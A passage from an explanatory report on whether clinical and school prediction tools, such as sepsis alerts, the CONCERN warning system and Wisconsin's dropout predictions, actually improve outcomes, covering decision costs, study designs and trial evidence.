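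| | Quality of life | Health service |
|---|---|---|
| Home care, patient dies within a year | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Home care, patient survives | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Usual care, patient dies within a year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Usual care, patient survives | 0 | 0 |

With these costs, the prediction is pointless because home care is better than usual care whether or not the patient dies, so every patient should get it. This is the case Elkan described in which a false positive costs less than a true negative. For 1,000 patients, the total quality-of-life cost is 220 with usual care for everyone, −220 with perfect predictions, and −610 with home care for everyone.

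Yu and colleagues nevertheless set the threshold at 25%, where the F1 score is highest, without using their costs. If needless home care added 1.5 to the quality-of-life cost instead of 0.5, the costs would justify a threshold of 20% and doctors would have a use for the model.

The chart may also be too complicated. The nurse scheduling study tested a simpler one, a forecast line with a shaded band showing uncertainty. Participants were asked to identify the days when the forecast of care demand was least uncertain, and they found only 41% of them on average. Many looked at the height of the band instead of its width, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. The band also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. For an individual patient, a doctor needs only the expected results of the two options. With the costs above and a 30% risk of death, the expected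 quality-of-life cost is −0.65 for home care and 0.30 for usual care.

GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, wrote the four summaries. A clinician who had helped to develop the system rated them for ten invented patients on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question that the summary answers | Reliability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is the prediction? | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| What do the cost curves mean? | 4.0 | 2.1 |
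| How could the doctor reduce the uncertainty? | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| How could the doctor reduce future risks? | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The summary of the prediction scored well, but the one about consequences, the system's main innovation, got only 2.1 for accuracy because it included speculation about quality of life and costs. The clinician also found some of the advice overconfident or unrealistic. Two outside clinicians were more positive about the system as a whole and said it improved their assessment of risk. They had mixed opinions of the cost curves, and they took a while to learn to combine information about one patient with information about the whole group.

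None of this shows whether doctors would make better decisions with the system. Showing people the consequences of their options can change their choices, as the slides about harms did in the bowel cancer study described earlier, but slides that stressed the benefits might have changed those choices in the opposite direction.

A proper test would randomly assign clinicians to see the risk alone, the risk with an explanation, or the risk with the expected results of each option, and then score their decisions using costs agreed beforehand. Those costs would have to differ from the ones in the table, because with the table's costs, clinicians would score highest by ignoring the display and always choosing home care.

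## Do prediction tools improve outcomes once they are in use?

Better decisions in an experiment don't guarantee better outcomes, such as more patients surviving or more pupils graduating. Suppose a hospital switches on a sepsis alert, and 10% of the patients it flags die. To judge the alert, the hospital would need to know how many of the flagged patients would have died without it. The hospital can't work this out from the model's accuracy, so it has to compare similar patients with and without the alert.

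Few studies compare outcomes with and without a prediction tool. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) looked for studies that gave clinicians an AI tool in general adult care and compared the results with usual care. They screened 438 records and found nine studies that qualified. Four reported fewer deaths, but only one of those four was a randomised trial. Only one of the nine studies tested a language model. It was a 2024 trial of GPT-4, which is now outdated, and it used written cases and found no significant improvement in doctors' reasoning.

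*Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (Rostam Niakan Kalhori, Haghi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of systems that warn staff when a patient is getting worse. Only three were randomised trials. The benefits reported most often were earlier warnings and greater accuracy.

A warning system can even get regulatory clearance based on its accuracy. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested a warning score on 205,946 new admissions to 21 American hospitals and found an AUC of 0.83. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the score for use based on these results. The study compared eCARTv5 with other scores, but it didn't compare patients' outcomes with and without the score.

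Trials are probably scarce partly because they need so many patients. Suppose an alert lowers deaths from sepsis from 11.2% to 9.3%, roughly the improvement reported in one study discussed below. A trial would need about 4,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial that measures how quickly patients get antibiotics can be much smaller, but faster treatment doesn't always mean that more patients survive.

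### Which comparisons to trust

Randomised trials use chance to decide which patients' clinicians have the tool, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Researchers can randomise individual patients, but staff who see alerts for some patients may start to treat the others differently too. Many trials therefore randomise whole wards or shifts (cluster randomisation). A hospital that eventually wants the tool everywhere can randomise the order in which wards start using it. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial of this kind.

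A before-and-after study compares the same hospital in two periods. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that other events at the same time can strongly distort the result. For example, deaths might fall because of a new antibiotic policy.

A before-and-after study is stronger when it includes a comparison group. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, a warning system for general medicine wards, that also followed other medical wards without alerts. If the death rate fell by 3 percentage points on wards with alerts and by 2 points on the others, the researchers would attribute only 1 point of the drop to the alerts.

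Comparing patients whose doctors responded quickly to an alert with patients whose doctors responded slowly gives only weak evidence of whether the alert helps. Suppose an alert has no effect. It flags 500 patients with clear symptoms, of whom 10% die, and 500 with confusing symptoms, of whom 20% die. Doctors respond quickly to 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Even if response speed makes no difference within either group, about 13% of patients with a quick response die, compared with 17.5% of those with a slow response, because the quick responses include a larger share of clear cases.

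| | Clear cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick response | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Slow response | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

The death rate is about 4 percentage points lower after a quick response, even though the speed of the response did not affect whether any patient died. Researchers can adjust for differences between patients that appear in the records, but not for those that only the doctor could see.

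Here are six of the nine studies that Taj and colleagues reviewed, with their ratings of the risk of bias. (The ratings come from two scales. "Some concerns" is the middle rating for a randomised trial, and "serious" is worse than "moderate" for the other designs.)

| Tool | Comparison | Main result | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-trace warning, Taiwan | Randomised patients | Deaths within 90 days: 3.6% with, 4.3% without | Low |
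| Sepsis flag and pharmacist message, US | Randomised patients | Time to antibiotics: 2.3 hours with, 3.0 without | Low |
| Sepsis alert, Thailand | Randomised shifts | Antibiotics within an hour: 68.4% with, 60.1% without | Some concerns |
| Advance Alert Monitor, US | Hospitals with it and hospitals still waiting | Deaths within 30 days of an alert 16% lower | Moderate |
| COMPOSER sepsis alert, US | Before and after | Deaths in hospital 1.9 points lower | Moderate |
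| TREWS sepsis alert, US | Quick and slow responders | Deaths in hospital 3.3 points lower | Serious |

The four relative reductions in deaths are all between 16% and 19%. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the TREWS figure compares two responses to the same alert, while the others compare having a tool with not having one. For this reason, Taj and colleagues did not pool the TREWS and COMPOSER results.

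### Sepsis alerts

TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five American hospitals. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they got antibiotics. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The invented example above showed a slightly larger gap even though its alert had no effect. The adjustment makes the TREWS estimate better than a raw comparison, but clinicians may still have confirmed alerts promptly more often when the diagnosis was clear or the ward was well staffed.

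COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that alerts nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego. Its developers compared 145 days with the alert to the 705 days before it. They used a statistical model to predict how many patients would have died without the alert, given how ill the patients were, the season and the existing trend. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 fewer patients died than predicted. The 95% interval corresponds to about 3 to 40 fewer deaths. The study had no comparison hospital, and the earlier period began in January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, so other changes in care could account for part of the improvement.

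The Thai trial has a better design but measured a less important outcome. It randomised shifts in one emergency department and covered 574 patients with sepsis. When staff had the machine learning alert, about 8 more patients in every 100 got antibiotics within an hour, but the typical wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The other shifts had a conventional rule-based alert, so the trial measured what machine learning added to an existing system. Taj and colleagues had concerns about the trial, partly because staff knew which alert they had and the two groups differed in size (256 and 318 patients).

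In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025) rated the Thai trial as low risk throughout, but their checklist was designed for studies of prediction models, not for studies of what happens when people use them. Even with that checklist, they rated the analyses of TREWS and COMPOSER as high risk.

In the 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model, described earlier, Wong and colleagues checked the predictions of the version in use at the time. They didn't measure whether patients did better with it. The poor predictions were a good reason to doubt that version, but they aren't evidence of how later versions perform.

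### The CONCERN trial

The most impressive result comes from CONCERN, a system that uses nurses' records to estimate how worried they are about a patient. A worried nurse tends to take more measurements and write more notes, sometimes before the vital signs look alarming. Every hour, a model turns these patterns into a score, which the whole care team sees as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list.

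In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four American hospitals so that staff in half of them saw the system's icon. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower in the units with the icon (95% interval 22% to 47%).

The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. NEJM Journal Watch gives its death rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without, or one death fewer for every 250 stays. The preprint reported an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, a figure still on Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page. The corrected reduction is about 4%, according to Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*.

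Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed them among the outcomes to reduce. However, staff may have been quicker to move patients who needed intensive care, which would be a good thing.

But the increase in unplanned transfers also makes the main result harder to interpret. The preprint counts a death only if it was the patient's first adverse event, so it seems to leave out patients who died after an unplanned transfer. More transfers could then reduce the number of counted deaths even if just as many patients died.

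This could explain only part of the difference. The icon group had about 130 fewer counted deaths than it would have had at the usual-care rate. A follow-up analysis listed by Columbia University covers 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer from a ward. If these were all such stays in the trial, the icon led to roughly 120 extra transfers, and most of those patients probably survived. The follow-up also found that transferred patients were less likely to die if they came from a ward with the icon. This may be because staff acted in time, or because they transferred more patients who were less ill.

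CONCERN is only one trial, and the others don't show clearly whether prediction tools improve outcomes. Yin and colleagues found 28 randomised trials of hospital monitoring systems and could pool six of them, with 13,716 observations, to estimate the effect on deaths. For systems based on predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 2.31, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. The pooled estimate leaves out CONCERN, which had over four times as many stays as all six trials together. Yin and colleagues had very low confidence in all of their pooled comparisons.

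### Predicting who will drop out of school

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin predicted which pupils would graduate. Perdomo and colleagues checked the predictions against the outcomes of about 215,000 pupils and found an AUC of 0.80, a little below an earlier estimate of 0.86. The predicted chances of graduating were too low, but pupils with higher predictions graduated more often. This error may do little harm when schools use the predictions to decide which pupils to look at first, which was their main use in Wisconsin.

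However, the system underestimated graduation rates more for White pupils than for others. In groups where 80% of pupils graduated, it had given White pupils about a 35% chance of graduating and other pupils about 60%. A school that started with the lowest predictions would therefore have helped White pupils before others who were just as likely to drop out.

It remains unclear whether the system raised graduation rates. The 5-point gain from a high-risk label could be due to chance. A moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one had an estimated effect of 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7. An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

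The 5-point estimate is very uncertain because it relies on only 1,888 pupils near the cutoff between the two categories. It also measures the effect of the label, not of the whole system, so it would miss any benefit that came from schools paying more attention to all their pupils because of the predictions.

Trials of similar systems elsewhere were also disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues cite a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly fewer pupils who were often absent, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

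Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have done just as well without individual predictions. The state's school districts are highly segregated by income and race, and five schools account for 10% of all dropouts. Once a model includes facts about a pupil's school and district, adding the pupil's own test scores and absences improves its predictions only slightly. The state could therefore send help to whole schools, which would be cheaper and easier to explain. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be more practical for officials to act on.

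The argument depends on help working equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring mostly helps pupils who have just begun to miss lessons, a school would need to know who they are. Perdomo and colleagues also caution against applying their findings to very different places, such as New York City. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a study of eviction prevention in which choosing individuals to contact worked much better than choosing neighbourhoods.

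### Why some tools helped more than others

Many researchers think that what happens after an alert matters as much as the prediction. Advance Alert Monitor, which ran in 19 American hospitals, scores patients every hour. Specially trained nurses review the scores remotely and contact the hospital's rapid response team when they are concerned. The American sepsis trial in the table sent a message to a pharmacist as well as a flag to the doctor. With these alerts, patients got antibiotics sooner and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days under standard care. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the state didn't prescribe any particular help for high-risk pupils, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody systematically recorded what help schools gave.

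This pattern suggests that an alert should come with a specific action, but the evidence is weak, partly because the tools also differed in their models, patients and settings. The sepsis trial tested the flag and the pharmacist message together, so it can't show which of them helped. CONCERN is a counterexample because its icon didn't require any action and the hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to patients who were getting worse.

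A tool can also change what doctors do without a visible effect on survival. In another Taiwanese trial, an alert for weak hearts led doctors to consult cardiologists more often about high-risk patients and to diagnose more cases, but deaths within 30 days stayed about the same. Thirty days may have been too short to see a benefit. Taj and colleagues also rated this trial as having a high risk of bias, partly because the researchers had changed how they defined the main outcome.

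Staff also need time to respond. Amusa and colleagues describe a study of two Duke University hospitals that used alerts based on NEWS, the vital-signs score that preceded NEWS2. The system produced 175,357 alerts, about four per patient, and nurses ignored 86% of them. The study found no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. COMPOSER, by comparison, sent each nurse fewer than two alerts a month. Duke also had a model that predicted which patients would soon return to hospital, but staff could offer extra help for only about a quarter of the discharges it flagged.

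An alert can't help if everyone ignores it, but it is less certain that Duke's patients would have done better with fewer alerts. The Duke result doesn't rule out a benefit from the alerts, since its interval for the larger hospital includes a 16% reduction in risk.

The evidence on timing is weaker still. An alert should arrive before staff recognise the problem and early enough for treatment to work. CONCERN's developers say it can identify deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other systems. In a later analysis of only 54 patients who developed sepsis, those who moved to intensive care sooner after their score rose were more likely to survive, but the timing of transfers was not randomised. Early warning alone isn't enough. When Churpek and colleagues compared four scores at their moderate-risk thresholds, NEWS gave the longest warning, a median of 17 hours, yet the NEWS alerts at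 Duke had no clear benefit.

Yin and colleagues found no trial that directly compared rule-based alerts, predictive models and continuous monitoring. They also say that their review can't establish whether how well a tool fits into staff routines matters more than how sophisticated its model is. A hospital could test this by using the same model on every ward and randomising wards to different responses. On some wards, staff would only see an icon, while on others a nurse would also have to visit each flagged patient within an hour. If fewer patients died on the wards with visits, the difference would be due to the visits, because the predictions would be the same.
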